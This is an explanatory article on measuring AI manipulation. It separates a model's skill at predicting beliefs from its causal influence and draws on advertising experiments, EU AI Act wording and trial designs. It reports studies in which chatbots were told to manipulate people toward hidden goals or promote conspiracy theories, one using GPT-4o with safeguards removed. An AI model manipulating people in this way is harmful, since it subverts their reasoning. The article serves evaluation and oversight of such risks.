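# Telling prediction apart from causal influence when evaluating AI manipulation

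## What is the difference between predicting a belief and changing it?

Evaluations of AI manipulation measure whether and how AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, can change what people believe or do. The most direct evaluations record what people believe or choose after talking with a chatbot. Those beliefs depend partly on the chatbot and partly on what each person would have believed anyway, so a system that is good at predicting people's beliefs can appear to have caused them.

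Suppose a chatbot's operator wants people to reject the claim that their town's tap water is safe. The chatbot reads the public posts of 1,000 residents, identifies 100 who it predicts will reject the claim, and sends each of them a message arguing that the water is dangerous. A week later, a survey finds that 90 of the 100 reject the claim.

The chatbot forecast well, since it was right about 90 people in 100. But nobody knows whether it influenced anyone, because nobody knows how many of the 100 would have rejected the claim without the message. If 90 would have, the message made no difference to the total. If only 30 would have, it added 60 rejections. If 95 would have, it backfired and reduced rejections by five. The survey result is the same in all three cases, so it cannot separate disagreement that the message created from existing disagreement, which is rejection that was already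 there or would have arisen without the AI.

### Two outcomes for each person, only one of them visible

Statisticians handle this problem with potential outcomes, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and that Donald Rubin later extended to studies without randomisation. Each resident has two potential outcomes at the end of the week: Y(1) is what the resident would believe if the message arrived, and Y(0) is what the same resident would believe if it did not. Y(0) is the counterfactual for anyone who gets the message. If we score rejection as 1 and acceptance as 0, the effect of the message on one resident is Y(1) − Y(0). Since each outcome can be 0 or 1, there are four possible kinds of resident.

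| Without the message, Y(0) | With the message, Y(1) | Effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Rejects | 0 | Existing disagreement |
| Accepts | Rejects | +1 | The message changed the belief |
| Accepts | Accepts | 0 | The message failed |
| Rejects | Accepts | −1 | The message backfired |

Once the message has gone out, a resident who rejects the claim could belong to either of the top two rows, and asking that resident more questions will not show which one. The answer to "did the message change your mind?" is only the resident's opinion about Y(0), which may be wrong. A survey taken before the message does not measure Y(0) either, because a belief held one Monday might have changed by the next even without the message. For example, a burst water main might make the news in between, or the first survey might set people thinking about their taps.

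So the effect on any one person stays out of reach. The average over many people does not, and the reason is a small piece of arithmetic. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between outcomes with the AI's influence and outcomes without it:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E means the average over the group under study. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages (the second equality), so an evaluator can estimate E[Y(1)] from some people and E[Y(0)] from others, without seeing both outcomes for the same person. This works only if the two sets of people are alike in what they would have believed under each condition. Random assignment makes them alike on average, because a coin toss is unrelated to anyone's opinions about water.

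Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin for each of the 100 residents to decide who gets the message. Of the 50 who get it, 45 (90 per cent) reject the claim, compared with 44 (88 per cent) of the 50 who get nothing. The estimated effect of the message is 2 percentage points, far below the 90 per cent rejection rate. This estimate is very rough because, with groups this small, chance can easily make one group more suspicious than the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −10 to +14 points. With 5,000 people in each group and the same percentages, it would run from about 1 to 3.

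Even in a large trial, the average effect may be near zero because the message persuaded some residents and pushed an equal number the other way. The calculation also assumes that one resident's message does not change another's belief. That assumption fails if neighbours in the two groups talk to each other.

### What a forecasting score leaves out

A forecasting score compares a forecast with the outcome that occurred. The simplest score is the share of forecasts that were correct. More refined scores reward a forecaster for giving high probabilities to things that happen and low probabilities to things that don't. For everyone who received the message, the outcome that occurred is Y(1), their outcome with the message. None of these scores uses Y(0), their outcome without it, and improving the forecasts or refining the scoring rule doesn't change that.

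A chatbot can therefore predict beliefs poorly and still have a large influence on them. Suppose a second chatbot has no information about which residents distrust the water. It messages 100 residents at random and predicts that every one will reject the claim. Fifty do, compared with the 20 who would have rejected it without a message. Its predictions are no more accurate than a coin flip, but its messages raise the rejection rate by 30 percentage points. The first chatbot made 90 correct predictions but changed the rate by perhaps 2 points. An evaluator who ranked the two by accuracy would flag the first chatbot, even though the second had more influence.

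Prediction and influence are also hard to measure separately when one system does both. If a chatbot predicts that people will reject a claim and then argues for rejecting it, part of its accuracy may come from its influence on them. Alternatively, all of its apparent influence may be a selection effect, because it chose people who would have rejected the claim anyway. The accuracy figure is consistent with both explanations.

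### Changing a belief is not yet manipulation

A well-run trial establishes how far a message moved the average belief. Whether the message was manipulative is a separate question that depends on how it changed people's beliefs.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. They treat manipulation as the harmful subset that works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information. In rational persuasion, the persuader gives relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about their goals, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

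Papers in this field are easy to misread because they use "persuasion" in different senses. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, note that some authors use the word only for rational persuasion. Jones and Bergen prefer the broad sense, partly because people and AI systems instructed to change someone's mind tend to mix honest and dishonest methods. In that sense, persuasion is any communication that aims to change what a person believes or does, and manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason.

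In the town example, one version of the message might contain genuine laboratory readings showing lead above the legal limit, and another might contain an invented story about a poisoned child. Each could raise rejection by 20 points, so a trial comparing either message with silence would measure the same effect. Yet residents who read the genuine readings would have changed their minds for a good reason. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier large experiments in which supplying relevant facts was a main source of AI persuasion. A chatbot that changed people's beliefs may therefore have done so by informing them.

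Evaluators distinguish efficacy from propensity. Efficacy is how much a model changes beliefs or behaviour relative to a baseline. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. King, of Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026). Efficacy is a causal quantity, so estimating it requires Y(0), the outcome under the baseline condition. Researchers can measure propensity by counting manipulative tactics in transcripts, without a control group.

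Propensity and efficacy match two kinds of harm that Akbulut and colleagues distinguish. They argue that manipulation is always harmful as a process, because it is an attempt to subvert the target's deliberation. It also causes harm in the outcome only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. A chatbot that sent the poisoned-child story to residents who already distrusted their water would have high propensity and no efficacy, but it would still have done something wrong.

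Their own study covered 10,101 participants in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants stated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and stated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of learning. Some talked for at least five turns with a model that was told to use specific manipulative cues to pursue a hidden goal. Others talked with a model that had the hidden goal but was not told to use those cues and was told not to deceive. A control group read static information cards, which also favoured one side. The researchers measured efficacy as the change in belief relative to the control group. They deliberately called it "persuasive" efficacy because either honest argument or manipulative cues could have caused the change.

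In the study, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Reading transcripts and running trials with people are therefore poor substitutes for each other. Comparing the two chatbot groups comes closer to isolating the effect of manipulation, because it estimates what the instruction to manipulate adds. The comparison is still imperfect because both models had a concealed aim. Under the study's definition, rational persuasion requires transparent goals, so neither group talked to a purely rational persuader. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a clear line between manipulation and rational persuasion in many cases, such as when someone selectively uses true facts to support one side.

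### Who needs the distinction

Developers need to distinguish predicting a belief from changing it because some of them base safety decisions on what a model can do. Google DeepMind, for example, has an exploratory capability threshold for harmful manipulation. A developer who mistook prediction for influence could restrict a model that only predicts people's beliefs well, and could approve one that predicts them badly but changes them a great deal.

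In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anna Gausen defines influence counterfactually, as an AI system convincing someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. She reports findings from nearly 100,000 participants and calls randomised trials the gold standard for measuring such outcomes. The most common evaluations are cheaper automated ones, which she says focus on the model's side of the exchange. These can show that a model writes persuasive-looking arguments, but not how the arguments affect a reader who already held a view.

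European Union law uses the same idea in different words. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act (Future of Life Institute online edition) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must work by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" and must cause them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments to the Act did not change this wording.

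The phrase "would not have otherwise taken" refers to Y(0), what the person would have done without the technique. A system that only predicted that people would make a ruinous investment they were already set on would seem to fall outside the clause, however accurate its predictions. The standard of proof is looser than in science, though. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* always require a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique and the behaviour, but they do not require intent. The effects need not have fully materialised if an objective assessment sufficiently indicates that they are likely or that the system can produce them. A regulator could presumably meet that standard without a randomised trial, but not with accurate forecasts alone, because they are not evidence that the technique had any effect.

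The guidelines also contain a second counterfactual, which is easy to confuse with the one in the Article. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover, by describing manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not have made had they been fully aware of the influences at work. This compares a person under a hidden influence with the same person under a disclosed one, whereas the usual experiment compares a message with no message. The two comparisons can give different results, since a resident might reject the tap-water claim only because of the message and still reject it after learning exactly how the chatbot had composed it.

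Regulators have so far given few examples of how the ban applies. About a year after it took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recorded no announced enforcement action under any of the Act's prohibitions.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the Act, is broader than the Act's Article 5 ban. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified systemic risks and describes it as enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It names persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as the means, so the risk includes persuasion that looks honest, although Article 5 exempts lawful persuasion. The description has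 no "would not have otherwise" clause.

Under the chapter's rules on testing, signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, meaning results free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. The chapter's examples of how to show this include controlling for confounding variables and mitigating spurious correlation. A test is confounded if it credits a model with influence because the targets it chose gave the predicted answer. The targets' prior leanings explain both why the model chose them and what they later said, so the test doesn't show what they would have said without the model.

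## How can a model that only predicts look as if it persuades?

Evaluators often judge a model by comparing the people it messaged with people in general. The difference between the two groups is the sum of the part the message caused and the part that comes from which people the model chose to message.

### Splitting the gap in two

Call a person "chosen" if the model picked them and sent them its message. A survey afterwards gives the rejection rate among the chosen people, E[Y(1) | chosen], where the bar means "among". Suppose the evaluator compares this with E[Y(0)], the rejection rate in the whole population when nobody gets a message. The missing quantity is E[Y(0) | chosen], the rate at which the chosen people would have rejected the claim without the message. Subtracting it and adding it back leaves the total unchanged:

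E[Y(1) | chosen] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | chosen] + (E[Y(0) | chosen] − E[Y(0)])

The first term on the right is influence, the average effect of the message on the people who received it. The second is the selection effect, the amount by which the chosen people's rejection rate would have exceeded everyone else's even without the message.

Suppose 40 per cent of a population reject a claim. The model picks a group in which 75 per cent would reject the claim anyway, and after its message 80 per cent reject it. The apparent gain is 40 percentage points (80 − 40). The message caused 5 of those points (80 − 75), and the other 35 came from selection (75 − 40). If the model had sent blank messages, the apparent gain would still have been 35 points. If its message had backfired and cut rejection in the group to 70 per cent, the apparent gain would have been 30.

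The evaluator can measure the 80 and the 40 with surveys, but not the 75, because it is a counterfactual. Without further assumptions, the evaluator knows only that that number is between 0 and 100, so influence could be anywhere from −20 to +80 points.

The selection effect is also a measure of forecasting skill. Let C be 1 for people the model chooses and 0 for everyone else, so that P(C = 1) is the share of the population it chooses. Then

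E[Y(0) | chosen] − E[Y(0)] = Cov(C, Y(0)) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov, is zero when the model's choices are unrelated to what people would believe without it, and it grows as the model gets better at finding people who would reject the claim anyway. For a fixed number of messages, then, a better forecaster gets a larger selection effect. The limit in this example is 60 points, which the model reaches if every person it chooses was going to reject the claim. At that point it has nobody left to persuade. (Finding the people whom a message would move, known as effect targeting, is a different skill, and it can increase the influence term.)

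### Where selection enters

The tap-water chatbot chose people, and advertising systems routinely do the same. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) explains how Facebook's delivery system learns during a campaign which users tend to do what the advertiser wants, such as buying. It then raises the advertiser's bids for those types of users, so the people who see the advert are increasingly people who were likely to buy. The same algebra applies to anything else that a model or an evaluator can choose.

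A model that chooses which claim to argue against might look persuasive because it picks one that most people already reject. Suppose an evaluator lets a chatbot argue against any one of 20 claims about local policy, which on average 40 per cent of people reject. The chatbot picks the claim that a new parking charge is fair, which 70 per cent already reject. If 72 per cent of its readers reject the claim afterwards, an evaluator who compares that figure with the 40 per cent average will credit the chatbot with 32 points of persuasion, although 30 of them come from its choice of claim.

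A model can also look persuasive by choosing which side to argue. Some evaluators might count a success whenever a person ends up on the model's side. If the model can pick that side after reading the person's opening remarks, it can score well by agreeing with them. Suppose 100 people will finish evenly split, and nothing a chatbot says will change any of their answers. A chatbot that picks its side at random will match about 50 of the final answers. One that can correctly guess 75 of them from the opening remarks will match 75, without having changed anyone's mind.

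Surveying the same people before and after the message partly solves this problem, because it compares the chosen people with themselves. It does not help if the model chooses when to send the message, for example just after a water main bursts in the tap-water case. Online advertising has a similar problem called activity bias. People see an advert only if they are online during the campaign, and Gordon and colleagues point out that someone on holiday is likely to miss both the advert and the chance to shop.

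Selection can also happen after the message is sent, when an evaluator chooses which conversations to count. Imagine that 200 people talk to a chatbot that argues against a claim. Half already reject the claim, half accept it, and nobody changes their mind. The chatbot annoys the people who accept the claim, so 60 of them leave early, along with 20 of those who reject it. An evaluator who counts only finished conversations finds 80 people rejecting the claim and 40 accepting it, which gives a rejection rate of 67 per cent when the true rate is 50. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the message can affect who stays to the end.

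The same question applies to *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, a recent study of Facebook-style adverts on contested topics. Of its 48 quasi-experiments, which are comparisons without full random assignment, 46 had positive results. On average, people in the treatment group were 2.80 times more likely than the control group to answer a follow-up poll in line with the advert. The adverts may well have changed beliefs, but the ratio would also rise if seeing an advert made people who already agreed with it more willing to answer the poll.

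### How large the error has been

Friends influence each other and also tend to be alike, a resemblance sociologists call homophily. A habit that seems to spread from friend to friend may appear only because the friends share a taste for it. In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) tried to separate homophily from influence among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. They tracked the adoption of Yahoo! Go, a mobile application that Yahoo launched in July 2007.

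Researchers first paired users who had at least one friend on Yahoo! Go with randomly chosen users who had none. In the first two-week comparison, users with such a friend were nine times as likely to adopt the application. The researchers then paired each of these users with someone who had no such friend but had been about equally likely to have one, based on 46 characteristics such as location, phone use and the kinds of pages they read. The ratio fell to about three. For users with four or more adopting friends, random pairing gave an estimate seven times as large as matched pairing did. Random pairing overestimated influence most in the early weeks, because the first adopters were unusually similar to one another.

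Aral and colleagues concluded that influence could explain at most 49.8 per cent of adoptions among users with adopting friends. They treat this as an upper limit because friends may also be alike in ways Yahoo never recorded. Later work offers some evidence that this hidden similarity matters. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, used machine learning to infer people's preferences from their earlier adoption decisions, then matched people on those preferences. In the network they studied, this reduced the estimate of peer influence significantly more than matching on the earlier decisions or on other observable characteristics.

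Neither of these studies had an experiment to check against, so the true share of influence is still unknown. Advertising researchers have often had one. Search advertising is an obvious place to look for the error because its adverts reach people who are already searching for something, and some of them would have reached the seller anyway. In a 2015 paper on eBay's paid search adverts, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis used an experiment randomised across 210 media markets as their benchmark. Gordon and colleagues summarise the result as showing that measuring search adverts without an experiment can lead to highly suboptimal spending decisions.

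Gordon and colleagues tested whether advertisers could measure an advert's effect without an experiment. They used data on individual users from 15 advertising campaigns that Facebook ran as randomised experiments in 2015, each covering between 2 million and 140 million users. Facebook randomly assigned each user to a test group or a control group. When the campaign's advert won the auction to be shown to a control user, Facebook showed the runner-up instead. The delivery system therefore treated both groups alike, and the difference between their outcomes gave the advert's true effect. The researchers then set the control group aside and tried to recover that effect by comparing test users who saw the advert with test users who didn't.

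The two terms of the identity appear in real data from one retailer's campaign, although the baseline here is the people who did not see the advert, whereas the worked example used the whole population. Among test users, 0.079 per cent of those who saw the advert bought something, compared with 0.025 per cent of those who did not see it. (Gordon and colleagues multiplied all such rates by a secret constant for confidentiality, which does not change their ratios.) On these figures, the advert seems to have more than tripled purchases.

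The control group shows a smaller effect. Its overall purchase rate was 0.033 per cent, and 37 per cent of test users had seen the advert. If the 63 per cent of control users who would not have seen the advert bought at the same 0.025 per cent rate as unexposed test users, the other 37 per cent must have bought at about 0.046 per cent without seeing it. So of the 0.054-point gap between exposed and unexposed users, the advert caused 0.033 points and selection caused 0.021. The advert increased purchases by 73 per cent, which is a large effect for an advert but about a third of the increase suggested by the simple comparison.

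Gordon and colleagues also tried several ways of adjusting for differences between the people who saw the advert and the people who didn't. With the richest data, most of these methods came close to the truth for this retailer, but they did much worse across the campaigns. In half of the studies, every method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. The estimates were usually too high, though some were far too low.

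### The dispute over personality-matched adverts

The Facebook experiments compared showing people an advert with showing them none. When researchers compare two adverts, a delivery algorithm can distort the result even if the audience was divided at random beforehand.

This is the issue in a dispute over a well-known 2017 study by Matz and colleagues. According to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, they predicted social media users' personalities, focusing on extraversion and openness to experience, and tailored Facebook adverts to the predictions. In field experiments involving over 3.5 million people, they found differences in buying behaviour and concluded that adverts persuade better when they fit the audience's personality.

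Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook's algorithm chose who saw each advert within the target audience. Suppose two adverts target the same group of extraverts. The algorithm might show the first mainly to those who shop online every week and the second mainly to those who rarely do. The first advert would then sell more, even if the two were equally persuasive.

In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms "could pose a threat to the validity of field studies", but argued that this was unlikely to explain the pattern of their own results. The pattern gives their argument some support, because an advert that reached keener shoppers everywhere should do better with every audience, whereas they reported an advantage for adverts that matched the audience. Still, an algorithm that optimises each combination of advert and audience separately could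 in principle find keener shoppers for the matched adverts.

Newer evidence shows how often adverts being compared reach different kinds of people. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined two kinds of test at Meta, Facebook's parent company. The researchers divided each difference between the audiences' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary, and used 0.2 as the threshold for a meaningful difference, as is common. In 181,890 tests that compared adverts with each other, 22 per cent of the results exceeded that threshold. In 3,204 tests that compared an advert with a no-advert control group, only 0.16 per cent did. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time, but their main finding casts doubt on treating advert-against-advert tests as clean experiments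 on content.

Burtch and colleagues regard the difference in audiences as intentional, because advertisers usually want to know how an advert will perform when the algorithm helps choose who sees it. They found that advertisers can reduce the imbalance by using the same budget, targeting and placement settings for every advert. Only three tests in the large sample met their strictest conditions, and none of the three showed an imbalance. Neither did 17 more tests from a wider search, or one that the researchers set up themselves.

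None of this shows who saw the adverts in the 2017 study, which ran years earlier on an older version of the system. It supports the objection's general premise but doesn't show that the study's conclusion was wrong. Matched adverts may persuade better, but the experiment cannot establish by how much.

A no-advert control for each advert would have given a valid estimate of its effect on the people it reached, but the two adverts could still have reached different people. Similarly, if two chatbots each pick their own targets, an evaluator could measure both effects correctly and still not know which chatbot would be more persuasive with the same audience.

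### Why adjustment cannot be relied on

An evaluator without a control group can try to correct for selection afterwards, usually by comparing each chosen person with people who were not chosen but have similar records. This removes the selection effect only if the records include everything that affected both the choice and the outcome.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this approach under conditions about as favourable as it is likely to get. They had 663 large Facebook experiments and over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's own estimates of how likely the user was to respond. They tried a form of matching and a newer machine-learning method for estimating causal effects. The figures below are median lifts, where lift is the percentage by which adverts increased an outcome over what it would have been without them.

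| Outcome | Randomised experiments | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overstated the median lift for final steps nearly fivefold. The errors were worse in campaigns aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before, and in campaigns where more people would have acted without the advert. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer blame the data more than the statistical models. Facebook ran a new auction each time to choose who saw an advert, and platforms typically do not keep the details of such auctions.

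An evaluator cannot detect the remaining error by checking that the matched groups look alike. In the 2018 study, matching left only small recorded differences between exposed and unexposed users in all 15 campaigns, yet the estimated effects were often badly wrong.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that missing data is not the only difficulty with friendships. They borrow a question from parents, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Suppose that Ian and Joey are friends partly because both love thrills, and that nobody has recorded this. Joey jumped yesterday, which is evidence that he loves thrills. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also evidence that Ian loves thrills, which would make him more likely to jump today. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's, whether or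 not Joey influences him.

Adjusting for Ian's age, or even for whether he jumped last week, does not break this chain as long as the hidden trait still affects both the friendship and the jumping. Shalizi and Thomas show that a world with influence and a world without it can produce exactly the same records, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more records of the same kind. Assuming that the relationships are linear doesn't solve the problem either.

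Christakis and Fowler proposed a test for influence based on one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should flow mostly from Joey to Ian, so Joey's behaviour should predict Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found that kind of asymmetry, so the test cannot establish that influence occurred.

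Researchers can separate influence from similarity between friends if they can record the part of the hidden trait that shapes friendships, or the part that shapes behaviour. Aral and colleagues' matching implicitly relies on this, since it works fully only if their 46 characteristics contain everything relevant. Shalizi and Thomas call the general plan of identifying and measuring every relevant variable "Utopian". Adjustment works better when the records include people's past behaviour of the same kind, as with repeat purchases, but people have no such history with a claim they have just encountered.

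An AI model's choice of targets can play the role that friendship plays in this argument. The hidden trait might be a weary tone in a resident's posts that the model detected but the evaluator didn't code. Unlike sociologists, AI evaluators can save everything the model read before it chose. If the choice depended only on that material, adjusting for the material would in principle remove the selection effect.

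But adjustment also requires overlap, which means that for every kind of person the model chose, there must be similar people it did not choose. If the model messages every resident whose posts read a certain way, the evaluator has no similar residents to compare them with. The evaluator then has to create a comparison group by randomly selecting which of the people the model chose will receive its message.

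## Which experimental designs separate influence from prediction?

The effect a randomised trial measures depends on when the evaluator randomises. If the evaluator randomises before the model selects anyone, the trial measures the model's effect on the whole population. Randomising after selection measures the message's effect on the people the model selected. The evaluator can also randomise which side the model argues, to measure how far it can push people in a direction it did not choose.

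### Random contact

In the simplest trial, the evaluator splits the town's residents at random into two groups before the chatbot sees any of their posts. The chatbot may message anyone in the first group and nobody in the second. A week later the evaluator surveys everyone in both groups, including those the chatbot did not message, and subtracts one rejection rate from the other.

Skill at prediction cannot produce a difference between the groups here. The chatbot may write only to residents who already distrust the water, but the second group contains about as many such residents, and the comparison includes them too. The timing of the message doesn't matter either, because news of a burst main reaches both groups.

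Comparing whole groups dilutes the effect. If the chatbot messages one resident in ten and raises rejection among them by 5 percentage points, the rate in its whole group rises by only 0.5 points, which is hard to tell from chance. Dropping the residents it ignored and comparing only the messaged ones with the second group would bring back the selection effect. The trial also can't measure how well the chatbot predicts, since nobody knows which members of the second group it would have picked. And unless the second group does something comparable, the trial can't separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of being contacted at all.

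### Random direction

A chatbot that guesses which way people lean and then agrees with them can look persuasive without changing anyone's mind. Evaluators can prevent this by randomly assigning which side the chatbot argues. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings lay between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. After a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes, participants rated their belief again.

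When the chatbot's side is assigned at random, knowing which way someone leans doesn't help it match their final answer, because half the time it has to argue the other way. A chatbot that matches 75 of 100 final answers only because it chose its side after people's opening remarks would match only about 50 with a randomly assigned side.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The 25.7-point difference is the effect of telling the model to argue for the theory rather than against it.

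Costello and colleagues did not include a group that received no persuasion, because earlier studies with the same set-up had found almost no change in people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. Suppose belief would have risen by d points anyway, perhaps because describing a theory makes it seem more plausible. Arguing for the theory then raised belief by 13.6 − d points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 + d. The swing is the sum of these two effects, so it is 25.7 points whatever d is. But the difference between the two effects is 1.5 − 2d, so a one-point increase in d would change it by two points. The finding that the model promoted theories about as well as it debunked them therefore depends on the earlier control groups.

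Standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, gave similar results in the second experiment. In the third, the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting a theory dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when debunking one hardly changed. The fourth experiment compared newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each produced a swing of about 40 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and people assigned to hear it promote one ended up 14.0 points less convinced.

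Those participants also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would publicly post in favour of their theory by 23.9 percentage points, but promoting the theory raised that share by at most 8.8 points with any model. A large change in private belief may therefore be a poor predictor of what people will do.

Because chance decided the direction, the researchers could also estimate who moved most. The estimated swing was 39.1 points for the quarter of participants who were easiest to persuade and 17.5 for the quarter who were hardest. People who trusted AI more moved further, whichever side the chatbot argued. These estimates predict the chatbot's effect on people, but randomizing the direction does not measure the ability to predict what people would answer anyway. Including only unsure people also limits the results, since a model selecting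 for existing disagreement would choose people who had already made up their minds.

### Belief before and after

A trial with a control group can also measure belief in both groups before and after the messages are sent. The estimated effect of the messages is then the average change in the group that received them minus the average change in the control group. Subtracting each person's starting belief corrects for chance differences in prior belief between the groups.

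Without a control group, comparing people's survey answers before and after a chatbot writes to them can mislead because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. If the chatbot writes to people whose first answers were exceptionally trusting, some of them will have answered in a good mood or misread the scale. Their next answers will drift back towards their usual level even if the chatbot has no effect. A control group chosen by the same rule will drift back just as far on average, so subtracting its change from the chatbot group's change removes the drift.

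The first survey may change how people react, since someone who has just written down a number may feel bound to defend it. The estimate would be correct for people who have recently answered a survey but too low for everyone else. An evaluator can check for this by skipping the first survey for a random half of each group.

### Withholding the message at the last moment

Advertisers want to know what people who saw an advert would have done without it. One traditional method shows a control group a charity's advert instead, then compares the people who saw each advert. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why this fails when an algorithm chooses the audience. In its hypothetical example, a campaign for Louboutin shoes uses a sea turtle charity's advert as the control. The algorithm learns to show the shoe advert to people who read fashion sites and the charity's advert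 to people who read nature sites. Any difference in shoe purchases between the two audiences then mostly reflects how much they already liked shoes.

In their alternative, control users see whatever would have appeared if Louboutin had not been advertising. Whenever one of them loads a page, the advertising platform works out whether the shoe advert would have won the space and, if so, records a "ghost ad". The platform can then compare people who saw the advert with control users who would have seen it.

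The same idea gives evaluators of AI a withheld-message control:

1. The model reads whatever it normally reads, picks a person, writes the message and records its forecast of that person's answer.
2. Software that the model cannot see or influence tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the message goes out. On tails, the person gets whatever they would have got if the model had never picked them.
4. The evaluator later surveys everyone the model picked, heads and tails alike.

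The tails group gives E[Y(0) | chosen], the rate at which the chosen people reject the claim without the message. It also cleanly tests the model's forecasts, because nothing the model wrote can have helped them come true. The model must choose people before the toss, since otherwise it could pick easily persuaded people on heads and stubborn ones on tails.

Sometimes a message goes out but nobody sees it. Google's display network had this problem because websites could reject an advert after the platform had selected it. Johnson and colleagues solved it by running a simulated auction for both groups and flagging everyone for whom the advert won. They then calculated

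effect on people reached = (E[Y | flagged, heads] − E[Y | flagged, tails]) / P(reached | flagged, heads)

If the heads and tails groups differ by 4 points and 80 per cent of the heads group opened the message, the effect on those who opened it is 5 points, assuming an unopened message has no effect. Comparing only the people who opened the message with the whole tails group would be a mistake, because people who open messages may differ from people who don't.

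Johnson and colleagues tried the method on a sporting-goods retailer that advertised to recent visitors to its website, who might well have bought something anyway. The simulation flagged 566,377 users over two weeks, and the platform withheld the adverts from about 30 per cent of them. The adverts raised website visits by 17 per cent and sales by 11 per cent. Comparing everyone eligible, whether or not the platform would have shown them the advert, would have made the variance of the estimates 6 to 16 times as large. Facebook nonetheless uses that broader comparison, according to Gordon and colleagues, although it fills the control group's advert slots in the same way. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) estimates that the method cut the cost of Google's experiments by an order of magnitude, and reports that a later analysis of the method covered 432 field experiments.

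The two groups match only up to the first message. After that, the platform reacts to what people do, for example by showing more adverts to someone who clicked. A chatbot reacts even faster, since its second message depends on the reply to its first. The evaluator should therefore count outcomes from the first toss and treat everything that follows as part of the effect. Comparing people who received five messages with people for whom the model planned five would be a mistake, because the number of messages someone in the heads group received depends partly on how they responded.

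### The four-cell experiment

A withheld-message control covers only people the model picked. To learn whether the model's choice of people adds to its influence, the evaluator needs a second pair of groups, made up of people picked at random from the same population. The model writes messages for these people too, without being told that it didn't pick them, and a coin flip again decides whether each message is sent. The rejection rates might look like this.

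| | Message withheld | Message delivered | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People picked at random | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| People chosen by the model | 75% | 80% | +5 points |
| Difference | 35 points | 34 points | −1 point |

The left-hand column measures predictive skill. Nobody in it received a message, and the chosen people reject the claim 35 points more often than random people. The right-hand column measures influence, which is 6 points on random people and 5 on chosen ones. The difference, −1 point, is the interaction. A positive interaction would mean that the model had found people whom its message moved more than average.

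Comparing 80 per cent with 40 would again mix prediction with influence. Comparing 80 with 46 is just as wrong as a measure of influence, even though both of those groups received messages from the model, because most of the 34-point gap existed before any message arrived.

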